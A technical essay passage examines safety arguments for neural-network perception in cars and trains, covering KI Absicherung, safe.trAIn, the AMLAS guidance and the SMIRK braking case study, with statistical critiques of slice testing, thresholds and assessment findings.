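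The requirement of an even spread has a practical purpose. The criterion is supposed to ensure that the detector and the components behind it, which compare its output with radar and laser data, rarely miss the same pedestrian. Let scenario *k* make up a share *p*ₖ of the pedestrians, and let the detector miss a fraction *r*ₖ of them and the radar check a fraction *s*ₖ. If the two fail independently within each scenario, the share that both miss is

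Σ *p*ₖ *r*ₖ *s*ₖ

If *r*ₖ is the same in every scenario, it can be taken outside the sum, and the result is the product of the two average miss rates. With 3.47% for the detector and 2% for the radar, this would be 0.07%. But the radar might also have trouble with children behind parked cars, missing 40% of them and 1.6% of other pedestrians. Its average would still be about 2%, but both components would miss the same 0.25% of pedestrians, more than three times the product. A developer who multiplies the averages is therefore assuming that the radar's miss rate is the same in every scenario, whether or not the safety case mentions it.

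No real detector could meet the criterion if it is taken literally. The project's results show that detection quality rises with the size of the pedestrian in the image, so errors are not spread equally between near and distant people. Equality is also impossible to confirm from a sample. If the true error rate were 5% in every slice, a sample of 500 pedestrians from one slice would typically show a rate between 3% and 7%, and a sample of 25 would show no errors more than a quarter of the time. The criterion needs a tolerance, a list of scenarios and a minimum number of pedestrians in each. With those additions, it becomes the claim that no slice above a stated size is weak by more than a stated margin.

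### The cyclists

The project's researchers describe an ideal in which a network's performance can be drawn as a landscape. The horizontal dimensions are properties of the input. Some have a meaning in the scene, such as a pedestrian's age or the weather, and others are technical, such as blur or low contrast. The height is the network's performance, so a systematic weakness would appear as a valley. This landscape is hard to draw because there is far more test data than a person can look at, and because it is hard to find the dimensions that matter, especially as performance usually depends on several at once.

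Their remedy is an interactive tool that holds a table of metadata about each image and each pedestrian. The image metadata include brightness and the number of pedestrians, and the pedestrian metadata include size, position and how well the network detected that person. An analyst can query the table, plot one column against another and open the images for any group of plotted points.

In their example, the network marks pedestrians in the image pixel by pixel. Detection quality is measured by intersection over union, which is the area where the network's marking and the correct label overlap, divided by the total area that the two cover. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0. The analyst plots this score against the pedestrian's size in pixels. Larger pedestrians generally score higher, but some large figures have low scores. When the analyst draws a box around these points,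 the tool displays the corresponding images. Some of the figures labeled as pedestrians are riding bicycles, so the analyst hypothesizes that the network does not detect cyclists well enough.

The analyst recognised the bicycles by looking at pictures, so the method can find a property that nobody had labelled. This is an advantage over searching a fixed list of slices. But the example ends with a hypothesis, which isn't yet evidence of a weak slice.

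The analyst picked the figures because they had low scores, so the selection can't show how well the network detects cyclists in general. Suppose the box contained twelve cyclists. If the test data include 60 cyclists of that size, a fifth of them are poorly detected, which is alarming. If there are 2,400, the share is 0.5%, and the network may detect cyclists better than people on foot. To find out, someone has to label every cyclist in the data, including those the network detected well.

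A score may also be low even though the network found the person. If the label covers the bicycle and the network marked only the rider, the two overlap poorly. The developers therefore have to decide whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, what the label should cover and which scores count as a miss. They should also compare cyclists with people on foot of similar size, visibility and position in the image. The cyclists may have scored badly because they were closer to the edge of the image, in which case anyone there would be at risk.

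Finally, the test has to use fresh images, because the images that suggested an idea cannot confirm it. An analyst who looks through a set of failures will usually find something that several of them share, and might equally have noticed backpacks or dark coats. Schwalbe lists conditions for evidence from any verification method: the method must measure what the claim needs, be known to work, and have been correctly applied. Performance claims also need the right metrics, statistical significance and representative test data. The cyclist example does not yet meet these conditions.

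Even a confirmed weakness on cyclists would be little evidence that the analyst had found every weakness. The cyclists stood out because they scored poorly despite being large in the image, and large figures usually score well. Poor scores on distant cyclists would not have stood out, because other small figures were also poorly detected. The same applies to a weakness on any group that is always small in the image. Later work from Fraunhofer IAIS, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), automated the search for weaknesses.

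### Evidence workstreams

To turn methods into evidence, the project set up what it called evidence workstreams, which bring together people in four roles who seldom work together. The method developer builds a measure against a particular insufficiency and specifies the data it needs. The data engineer manages the data set and estimates how well it covers the domain. The test engineer designs tests of whether the measure works. The safety engineer checks that the measure and the test results are valid and adds them to the assurance case.

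The team keeps a catalogue of possible measures and ranks them for each insufficiency. Before anyone implements the chosen measures, the test engineer designs the effectiveness tests, and the data engineer checks whether the data allow a statistically significant result. The method developer then implements the measure and runs the tests. If the measure is effective enough, it goes into the system and the safety engineer uses the results as evidence. If not, the team combines or tunes measures and tests again, or takes another from the catalogue. In Hüger's slides, each method developer works with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy", and each measure has its own metric, test strategy and "mini-GSN", a small fragment of the safety argument. The partners developed and evaluated about 80 mechanisms.

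Designing the test before implementing the measure is sensible because it is then harder to choose a test that exaggerates the measure's benefit. But repeating the loop makes it more likely that a useless measure will pass by luck. If a team tries 20 such measures, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A safety case should therefore report how many measures the team tried and include a final test on data not used in the selection. It would also help if someone other than the method developer ran that test.

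A slice search is a measure, so it should go through the same process. The natural way to test its effectiveness is to plant weaknesses and see what share of them it detects. The test engineer would design the test, and the data engineer would make sure that the planted slices were large enough. The project's account of its interactive tool contains no such test. It shows that an analyst can find weaknesses with the tool, but not what share of them the analyst would find.

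### How far the structure supports the six premises

The KI Absicherung argument is strongest on P5, the claim that the developers addressed the weaknesses they found. It requires a test of each measure's effect, and Schwalbe and colleagues add that developers should retest earlier failures, because retraining can bring old errors back. However, the project organises its measures by concern, so a measure against poor generalisation could lower the overall miss rate and pass its test while the miss rate for partly hidden children stayed at 50%. To support P5, the effectiveness test has to include a result for every slice on the list.

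The data engineer is responsible for P2, on sufficient data. P3, on accurate metadata, is among the safety concerns. The project also had a practical way to address it, because the partners generated synthetic images for training and validation, and rendering software can record exactly how old a figure is meant to be and how much of it is hidden. But Schwalbe and colleagues say that validating the realism of synthetic images is an unsolved problem, and a detector might do well on rendered children and badly on real ones.

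The project gives P1 plenty of attention but offers no solution. The template calls for coverage of all relevant aspects of the domain, and fortiss' *KI Absicherung*, one partner's account of its work, mentions metrics for the completeness of test data. A completeness metric needs a reference list to compare the data with. Otherwise it measures something internal to the network, such as which neurons the tests activated, and no one yet knows what level of that coverage would be enough. The template has no separate goal for P4, though the effectiveness tests could support it if someone applied them to the search.

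For P6, the project's researchers want the acceptance criteria to reflect the limits of both the network and the components around it. They acknowledge that defining an acceptable residual risk, with the support of society and the law, is still an open problem. Risk also depends on where a pedestrian is, so Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, argues for metrics that treat a person crossing directly in front of the car differently from one sitting on a distant bench.

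The researchers believe that developers can construct a convincing assurance case if the system design openly allows for the network's insufficiencies and the developers can determine the residual failures with sufficient confidence. The second condition is hard to meet because, as the researchers acknowledge, test results alone are unlikely to provide that confidence, so it has to come from combining the categories of evidence. They leave to future research how to combine quantitative and qualitative evidence and weigh one against the other. They also leave open how to derive evidence that the tests cover the ODD.

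These two gaps are connected because separate lines of argument can share a flaw, as Hawkins and colleagues warn. If the test data contain hardly any cyclists, the measured miss rate, the robustness tests on distorted copies of the images, and the check on confidence scores will all fail to cover them. Adding a few hundred pictures of cyclists would help, but a fourth test on the same images would not, because it would have the same gap.

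When the project ended, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* described the core result as an industry consensus on a method for creating evidence-based safety arguments. It said the partners would take this consensus to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800. Agreeing on how to build a safety argument is easier than agreeing that a particular one succeeds. Feifel still finds no conclusive and widely accepted safety argument for automated driving, and considers the application of ISO 21448 to perception an open question.

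## The argument structure of the safe.trAIn project

The partners in the railway project safe.trAIn, like those in KI Absicherung, organised their safety argument around a list of AI-specific concerns. They added a pass-or-fail requirement for each concern, and inspection companies assessed an example safety case at the end.

### A train without a driver

The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led the 16 partners, among them Fraunhofer, the standards body DIN and three inspection companies. According to *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the final report of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, the task is new because driverless trains have so far run mainly in closed systems such as metros. Regional lines carry a higher risk from obstacles, and spotting obstacles has always been the driver's job. Röhrig knows of no system that takes over this job completely.

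EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for all four safety integrity levels, the grades of rigour for safety functions. Röhrig still considers their use possible, but developers would have to justify it for their specific application and prove that their measures are effective enough for the level in question, because no ready-made package of measures exists. In DIN's final report, *Safe.trAIn*, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) also find no concrete standards or established development processes for AI-based perception. The project therefore needed its own way of deciding what a safety case for such a system must contain.

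### Four steps from a concern to a requirement

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe the method that the project used. Its "AI safety concerns" are the counterpart of KI Absicherung's DNN-specific ones, though the method is not limited to neural networks. It has four steps:

1. List the concerns. A team of AI specialists, railway experts and safety engineers starts from published lists, removes what does not apply and adds what is missing. A project that uses no synthetic images, for example, can drop the concern about synthetic data.
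2. Break each concern into goals for the use case, until a metric can provide meaningful evidence. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but developers can measure how well a detector works in fog.
3. Set a verifiable requirement for each goal. It must have a yes-or-no answer, and usually consists of a metric and a threshold. It can also be qualitative, for example that at least *n* independent experts have approved the reasons for the choice of model.
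4. Apply metrics and mitigation measures along the life cycle, from data collection to operation. If the evidence does not meet a requirement, the developers take measures and test again until it does.

The verifiable requirements make the argument stricter than one that only has to show that a measure helped. If the maximum miss rate for partly hidden children were 10% and retraining only reduced it to 30%, the developers would have to keep working or change the design.

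The outcome is a large table that lists concerns, life-cycle stages, requirements, measures and system components. A safety engineer can filter it by life-cycle stage and see which concerns still have no measure, but the table does not reveal concerns that nobody listed.

### The robustness of the track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on one component of the train that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. They measure its performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU), an average of the overlap score from the KI Absicherung cyclist example. They break one of the concerns, "lack of robustness", into three goals.

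The first goal is to show that deliberate attacks on the images are not relevant. The project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such attacks as negligible, so this goal requires a written argument approved by a team of experts.

The second goal is sufficient robustness against adverse conditions in the ODD. The team lists sensor noise, difficult lighting, disturbances on the sensor such as dust or droplets, bad weather, partial occlusion and geometric transformations of the image. The requirement is

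mIoU(*D*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ for every condition *i*

where *D*ᵢ is a test set for condition *i* and *v*ᵢ is a threshold that the team sets beforehand, taking into account how likely and how severe the condition is. Real images of all these conditions are scarce, so developers alter existing ones, for instance by changing brightness and contrast. The paper leaves every threshold as a symbol, because it illustrates the method and does not certify a detector.

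This is a requirement on slices, with one slice per condition. It uses an absolute limit instead of a margin above the average error rate, so a detector that is poor everywhere would fail. But it treats conditions one at a time, so with a limit of 10% per attribute, the variant of the invented detector that fails on combinations of rare attributes would pass unless the team put combinations on the list.

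A suitable value for *v*ᵢ is also hard to find. Suppose the camera captures a straight, level track from 20 metres ahead to the horizon. In the image, the track beyond a given distance is a triangle whose width and height are both inversely proportional to that distance. The part beyond 300 metres therefore takes up (20/300)², or about 0.4%, of the track's pixels. A detector that marked the track perfectly up to 300 metres and nothing beyond would score 0.996. The train's detection systems were supposed to reach 600 metres, according to *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the final report of TÜV NORD, another inspection company. An AI specialist might consider a threshold of 0.95 demanding, yet meeting it would show almost nothing about whether the train can stop in time.

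The third goal concerns conditions that nobody has listed. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to show that the list is complete, so they also want a search for unknown conditions that degrade performance, which they call a counterfactual analysis. The goal is that this analysis "has shown no unknown weaknesses". The requirement is

mIoU(*D*cf) ≥ *v*

where *D*cf is the data set that the developers create during the search. This comes closest to P4, the premise that the search finds the weak slices present, but the requirement does not match the goal. Suppose the set contains 1,000 images, and the detector scores 0.9 on 950 of them and 0.3 on 50 that show wet leaves on the rails. The mean is 0.87, so the detector passes a threshold of 0.85 although the search has just found an unknown weakness. A less thorough search that turned up only ten of the bad images would give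 an even better score of 0.894. The requirement should instead set a limit for each group of images that the search turns up, along with a minimum detection rate on planted weaknesses.

### Which concerns the project could handle

Zeller and Schnitzer report the method's results for the train's obstacle detection as a whole. Of the 22 concerns they list, they consider 17 manageable with existing methods, four not demonstrated and one irrelevant.

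| Concerns | Evidence or reason | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | A defined process for writing and maintaining the ODD | Demonstrable |
| Discriminative bias, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation, inappropriate splitting of the data | Methods for assessing data quality, some of them from the project | Demonstrable |
| Over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analyses, robustness tests, explainability evaluations | Demonstrable |
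| Planning of performance requirements, documentation, data sources, understanding of the data, design choices, transparency | Reviews, documentation, a user manual | Demonstrable |
| Hardware issues, integration issues, operational data issues | Tests on the target hardware, established software practice, field trials | Demonstrable |
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Ways to measure the gap, but no sufficient demonstration that it is harmless | Not demonstrated |
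| Unreliability in corner cases | No adequate way to identify the corner cases and to recognise unfamiliar scenes in operation | Not demonstrated |
| Uncertainty | Not part of the project's work | Not demonstrated |
| Data drift | Methods in the literature, not yet applied to the train | Not demonstrated |
| Concept drift | Obstacles will not change significantly over time | Not relevant |

For most of the 17 concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer name a kind of method that developers can use to mitigate the concern. "Demonstrable" therefore does not mean that the project ran a test and the detector passed. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues add in *safe.trAIn*, the final report of the Fraunhofer institutes, that the project had not defined thresholds for the metrics. The partners could therefore assess each metric's contribution to the safety case only qualitatively, by asking whether it already proved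 a safety goal or could plausibly address it. Without a value for *v*ᵢ, nobody can say whether the detector meets the robustness requirement, so the most distinctive part of the method remained largely untested. Weiß and colleagues expect that a quantitative assessment will be possible once someone derives thresholds for a real system.

The concerns that the project could not handle also weaken its arguments about some of the others. The robustness test uses artificially altered images, and Schnitzer and colleagues say that developers must justify that these reflect real conditions. As long as the gap between synthetic and real data is an open problem, the test at best demonstrates robustness for altered images. Robustness and this gap are listed separately, so an assessor who checks the concerns one by one can easily miss the connection.

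The case study does contain a plan for the gap. It limits how much the detector's average performance may differ between real and synthetic images, and how much the activity inside the network may differ. Schnitzer and colleagues include the second check because they consider a comparison of performance insufficient. The running example shows one reason. If the invented detector missed 5% of partly hidden children and 3.45% of everyone else on rendered images, its average miss rate would be 3.47%, the same as on real images, where it misses half of the partly hidden children. The comparison of averages would find no difference, and a slice search on the rendered images would find no weakness.

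Corner cases matter most for the claim about systematic weaknesses. To address this concern, developers would have to identify those in the ODD and show that the model performs well enough on them. That is close to what P1 and P4 require, so the project's own assessment leaves a central part of the claim unsupported. Zeller and Schnitzer also want a monitor that reliably recognises scenarios absent from training. Fraunhofer built a candidate monitor that compares parts of an image with a few examples of each known class and flags anything that resembles none of them. It flagged a shopping trolley on the track, but the researchers had to test it on generated images because they had few real images of unexpected objects.

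Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss concept drift on the grounds that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is a fair reason to exclude changes in what counts as an obstacle. But people's clothes and vehicles will change, and a data drift monitor would have to identify when these changes make the detector worse.

### Slice analysis among the data concerns

None of the 22 concerns is called "systematic weaknesses", but Zeller and Schnitzer do cite a paper on the subject, *Assessing systematic weaknesses of DNNs using counterfactuals* by Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2024). It is one of six works they cite together for the four data concerns, which they assign to the data acquisition and preparation phase.

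This placement implies that a weak slice is mainly a symptom of poor data. Often it is, and more pictures of the affected group will help. But a weak slice is defined by a model's errors, so developers can't find one until they have trained a model, and they have to search again after every retraining, even if the data stay the same. Some weaknesses also have little to do with data quality. The invented detector might have been trained on plenty of correctly labelled pictures of partly hidden children and still miss half of these children because so few pixels show them. If the slice search counts as a check on the data, a safety case could record it as complete before the final model exists.

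One citation is weak evidence of how the whole project saw slice analysis, and Weiß and colleagues give it a wider role. Fraunhofer supplied an automatic slice search, which listed the five slices on which the project's person detector performed worst. Fraunhofer also further developed the kind of interactive tool used in KI Absicherung. Weiß and colleagues link the interactive tool to six concerns, including inadequate specification of the ODD, inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. The results can therefore support many parts of the safety case, but none of the six concerns requires the developers to show that the search itself works.

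Fraunhofer devised a score for the interactive search, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the number of hours analysts spent examining the detector divided by the number of hours they were expected to need. If they find an unacceptable weakness, the score is 0.

The analysts tried this on a development version of the person detector, using RailSem19, a public set of railway images. The score was 0. The detector had found only 849 of 4,995 people, or 17%. Many of those people are tiny in the image, and the analysts discussed which ones matter for safety and how small a person must appear for a miss to be acceptable. They also found dense street scenes in which the detector missed several people, and images in which it found one person and missed the next. They suggested that safety engineers consider excluding inner-city areas from the ODD.

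A score of 0 is useful because it comes with a list of problems. A score of 1 would mean only that the analysts spent the expected time and found nothing unacceptable, which is weak evidence if the data are inadequate. For example, the images from the project's own test site contain only two people, so an analyst could study them at length without learning how well the detector recognizes children.

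### From a mitigated list to a safe component

According to Zeller and Schnitzer, demonstrating that the obstacle detection is safe requires showing that all AI safety concerns are sufficiently mitigated. This makes mitigation a necessary condition, but the safety case needs the converse inference, that the AI component is safe enough if the developers have mitigated every concern on the list. That inference can fail in several ways.

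Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the list of concerns may be incomplete, and recommend adding any that a particular use case reveals. They compare a published list to established methods of identifying hazards. The comparison is reasonable because conventional safety engineering cannot prove completeness either, but conventional engineers can draw on decades of experience with how brakes and relays fail. One level down, the goals may also fail to cover everything that the concern meant. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe it as typical of top-down arguments. Weiß and colleagues had the same problem with metrics, because they found no established procedure for deciding how many are enough.

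The thresholds rest on expert judgement. Zeller and Schnitzer explain that it may be impossible to determine clearly how a concern affects the safety of the whole train. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a definitive threshold for every metric could create false confidence, and want experts to discuss and document whether the evidence is adequate. Relying on expert judgement is sensible, but it makes the requirements less verifiable than their name suggests, because a second team could set a different threshold and reach the opposite verdict on the same detector.

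Even with a complete list and good thresholds, passing each requirement separately does not show that the detector is acceptable overall. Suppose the requirements allow rain, dirt on the lens and partial occlusion each to make the detector miss 5% of the people it would otherwise find. If the losses are independent, all three together make it miss 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Doubts accumulate similarly. If the developers are 95% sure of each of the 17 favourable judgements and the errors are independent, the probability that all 17 are right is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. The probability would be higher if errors tended to occur together, but the safety case would have to argue that they do.

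Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that addressing the concerns gives no estimate of the probability that the system will cause harm. They state that their method mainly strengthens confidence in the assurance process, and they see it as one of several parts of a safety case. This suggests moving the list of concerns from its place directly under a claim that the component is safe. In the scheme of Hawkins and colleagues, concerns such as inaccurate labels and inappropriate data splitting belong in the confidence argument. The safety argument would still need a measured failure rate and a link from it to the risk of a collision (P6).

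In 2024, Schnitzer and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the "absence" of AI safety concerns. In 2025, Zeller and Schnitzer mostly asked that concerns be "sufficiently mitigated", although they still used "absence" in places. The later wording is more accurate, because a deep neural network remains hard to explain after any number of explainability evaluations, and synthetic images will always differ from real ones in some way. The 2024 requirements already allowed for this by setting thresholds that permit a small amount of the problem to remain.

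But using the word "sufficiently" also means that someone has to state how much mitigation is sufficient and derive that amount from an acceptable risk. The project ended without such thresholds.

### The trial assessment

The assessment was a trial run by inspection companies that were partners in the project, and TÜV Rheinland had led the work on requirements for the safety case. This lack of independence matters less because the assessors did not approve everything. Röhrig reports that missing test data delayed the whole project, so the final safety case was available only towards the end and the assessment started late. The safety case was also largely limited to AI-related questions.

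TÜV NORD concludes that the approach seems suitable in principle, but that developers must carry it out more completely and thoroughly in many places, especially when proving that the measures are as effective as claimed. For the slice search, such proof would be a measured detection rate, which Fraunhofer's list of five weak slices does not provide. The evidence is not yet as mature as that for conventional software, and the detection system fell short of its required range. These findings support using the method as an outline for a safety case, but they do not support the conclusion that the example safety case succeeded.

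TÜV NORD also observes that assessing an AI system relies less on checking against rules and more on individual expert judgement than assessing a conventional system does. If experts set the thresholds and other experts judge whether they are adequate, the safety case has to explain why each threshold was chosen, because an assessor cannot judge whether a threshold is adequate just from knowing that it was met.

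The project did not examine whether its software tools were fit for use. TÜV NORD considers this check more important for AI than for conventional software, because the training tools produce the function from examples, and faults in them are harder to discover. The tools for finding weaknesses need the same scrutiny. Fraunhofer's slice search relies on a general image-and-text model to label each pedestrian, and Weiß and colleagues found that this model performed poorly on accessories and posture in real images. A faulty training tool may produce a noticeably worse detector, but a faulty search tool can produce an empty list of weaknesses, which gives the developers no reason to look for the fault.

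## The York patterns and a published safety case for pedestrian braking

Zeller and Schnitzer report that the safe.trAIn partners based part of their development process on the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS organises the safety argument by the steps of building a learned component, whereas both German projects organise it by what can go wrong with the component. A Swedish team later followed AMLAS from start to finish for a simulated braking system and published the whole safety case, including test results for each slice.

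### The six stages of AMLAS

In each stage, the developers produce a set of documents and use them to fill in an argument pattern drawn in GSN:

1. Scoping: the developers state which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Requirements: they translate these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, such as finding people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose.
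3. Data: they specify what the data must contain, gather separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and check all three.
4. Learning: they train candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and choose one.
5. Verification: people who are independent of the development team test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: the developers build the model into the system, test it there and plan for the mistakes they expect it to make.

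Developers can return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem in a later one. In one example from the guidance, a model is less accurate than expected, so the developers look through the images it got wrong. They find that it fails more often on images with bright sunlight, and they go back to stage 3 to collect more of them. This small slice search leads to a sensible repair, but it is only an example, and none of the patterns contains a claim that such a search would find the other weak slices.

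### Where a slice result fits in the patterns

In the verification pattern, each safety requirement has its own claim that the model meets it. The evidence can come from tests, mathematical proof or both, and each test uses the verification data relevant to the requirement. A result on one slice of the data is easy to include when a requirement is specific to that slice. Suppose the developers of the invented detector require it to find at least 90% of partly hidden children. The 50% miss rate on those 2,000 pedestrians is then direct evidence against the claim. If no requirement is specific to partly hidden children, the miss rate does not contradict any claim, and the argument can look complete without it.

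The data pattern supports the test results indirectly. Its top claim is that the data are sufficient, because the developers set the right data requirements and the data meet them. These requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. An assurance claim point links the data argument to the claim about the model, so the data argument is a confidence argument like those in the 2011 paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues.

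That is the right place for P2 and P3, but the pattern requires less for P2 than it appears to. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to look systematically for combinations of conditions that the data lack. Their example is a classifier for 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which gives 16,856 combinations. The check might reveal that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. One image would close that gap, but it wouldn't establish an error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate for that combination is below 5%, the developers would need 59 images, all classified correctly. Doing the same for every combination would take almost a million. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot have complete data, and ask developers to explain why the gaps don't matter.

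AMLAS comes closest to P4 in stage 6. The developers use the test results to keep an "erroneous behaviour log" of the mistakes they expect, and argue that the rest of the system will notice these mistakes and respond safely. In a justification node, they must explain why they believe they have identified the mistakes well enough. A measured detection rate would be good evidence here, but the guidance mentions only that a system safety analysis may help.

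| Premise | Where AMLAS covers it |
|---|---|
| P1, right dimensions | Stage 2 suggests basing robustness requirements on the ways in which inputs vary, and stage 3 requires a justification of the data requirements |
| P2, enough data | Stage 3 covers completeness and balance, without a minimum number per slice |
| P3, accurate metadata | Stage 3 covers the accuracy of labels and other metadata |
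| P4, search finds weak slices | No claim; the nearest element is the justification for the erroneous behaviour log in stage 6 |
| P5, weaknesses addressed | Stage 6 has claims about monitoring and response; retraining means returning to stages 3 and 4 |
| P6, acceptable risk | Outside the guidance, which takes acceptable risk targets as an input |

The log is much more useful if it records mistakes by slice. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames, and a system that compensates by taking the majority result over several frames. With five independent frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But the detector misses partly hidden children in half of the frames, and voting leaves that miss rate unchanged. If it missed a group in 60% of frames, voting would raise the miss rate to 68%. Anyone who relies on voting in a safety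 case therefore needs the miss rate of the worst group as well as the average.

### The SMIRK braking system

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, present what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not develop it. Their system, SMIRK, brakes automatically when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the training data, to prevent ghost braking (emergency braking for something that is not a person). SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

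The operational design domain is deliberately tiny. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings and green fields on both sides. The day is clear, the sun is overhead, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The detector and the cage together make up the pedestrian recognition component. On the verification data, Borg and colleagues report the following results for four of its performance requirements:

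| Requirement | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| In 99% of five-frame sequences, miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once | 99.87% | 97.7% |

The component easily meets two further requirements, on the accuracy of the pedestrian's position and on processing speed. The detector alone fails the requirement on false detections, so it needs the cage. With the cage, it falls short of the requirement on five-frame sequences. Borg and colleagues nevertheless report this requirement as met, because their results table allows 3% of sequences to fail while the requirement allows only 1%. The safety case is public, so any assessor can find the discrepancy by comparing the two passages.

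Other requirements cover robustness for pedestrians within 50 metres. The component must perform as required in every situation within the ODD, and must recognise upright people whatever their pose, size or appearance.

### Results for each slice

Borg and colleagues chose eight slices before testing, based on the known limits of the technology and on fairness between groups. "Occluded" here means that the box around the pedestrian touches the edge of the image, since the ODD contains no objects that could hide anyone. The miss rates below follow from the published counts:

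| Slice of the verification data | Pedestrians | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 m or farther (the counts stop at 80 m) | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Occluded | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
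| Female | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome slice and check the requirements again for them alone. Almost all of the missed children are more than 80 metres away, where they occupy only a few pixels and the requirements do not apply. The component finds 99.4% of children within 80 metres and misses 0.8% within 50 metres. The team concludes that the component meets its requirements for children, and records the long-range problem in the erroneous behaviour log. This is a good response because it applies the same limits to the slice as to the whole data set and explains where the misses are.

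The occluded pedestrians did not get the same treatment, although their miss rate is more than three times as high. Borg and colleagues note the lower accuracy in the log and explain that they expected it because occlusion is a known difficulty, but an expected weakness can still cause a collision. The detector alone misses 165 pedestrians within 50 metres and 165 occluded ones, so these are probably the same people. If so, the 7% limit applies to a group with a miss rate of 16%, or 22% with the cage. The system still meets the requirement because occluded pedestrians make up only about 1% of those within 50 metres. Someone at the edge of a single image may not be in danger, and the next frame may show them fully, but the safety case would have to include that argument.

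The male slice contains a weakness that Borg and colleagues do not discuss. The cage raises the number of missed males from 54 to 2,600. The only male figure in the verification data is a construction worker, who was not in the cage's training data. His clothes are a more likely cause than his sex, because the cage added only ten misses for the one male figure in the internal test data, who wears business casual clothes. A developer who relied on the slice's name might add more men to the training data, which would help only if they wore construction workers' clothes.

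The average for the slice also understates the problem. The cage adds 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these are of the construction worker. The three pedestrian figures in the verification data all go through the same scenarios, so he accounts for about a third, or 29,000, of the pedestrians within 50 metres. The component therefore misses him in about 9% of the images at close range, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues tested "male" and "closer than 50 m" separately, and both slices pass, so the failure shows only when the two are combined.

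The tests of the complete system do not show how serious this is. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which involved the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The scenarios cover every pair of conditions, such as a child at long range, but there are 2,430 possible combinations. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian in one frame can prevent SMIRK from braking for that person at all.

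In its hazard analysis, the team concludes that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses but can do nothing about ghost braking. This supports using the cage, since more misses may be acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms. But within 80 metres the cage removes 307 false detections and adds 2,762 misses. Most of the added misses are of one kind of person, and many of the false detections were of real children whom the detector had located imprecisely. Whether this trade is acceptable is a question for P6.

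### What slices chosen in advance can support

Because Borg and colleagues chose the slices before the test, nobody could select the flattering ones afterwards. With eight slices rather than thousands, it is also less likely that one would do badly by chance. The results are therefore reasonable evidence about those eight slices in the simulator, but weak evidence that no other weak slices exist, because the team did not look for any.

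Borg and colleagues could have searched for systematic weaknesses with little extra work. Scripts generated every scene, so the speed, direction and distance of each pedestrian are known exactly, and P3 holds almost by construction. In the crossing scenarios alone, the verification data combine three figures, two directions, four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances. Fixing one or more of these attributes gives 5,279 possible slices, and testing them requires only a new analysis of existing results. Borg and colleagues suggest that automated search could help pinpoint weaknesses, but leave it to future work.

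A search of this kind would still depend on P1 and P2. The team took the types of pedestrian from the simulator's catalogue of figures instead of from observations of traffic. The catalogue contains one child, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. If the nearly 68,000 images of him are treated as independent, they give the miss rate for the slice to within about 0.2 percentage points, but they all show the same child. The slice therefore shows how well the detector finds this boy at different distances and angles, but not how well it would find a different child, such as a girl in a raincoat.

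The project did estimate what it had overlooked when reviewing its requirements document. Reviewers first inspected the document independently, and the team then used capture-recapture methods to estimate how much work remained. The idea is that if reviewers mostly find the same problems, few others are likely to exist. A similar estimate of missed weak slices, based on two independent searches, would have been some evidence for P4.

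### Is the case too large, and is it complete?

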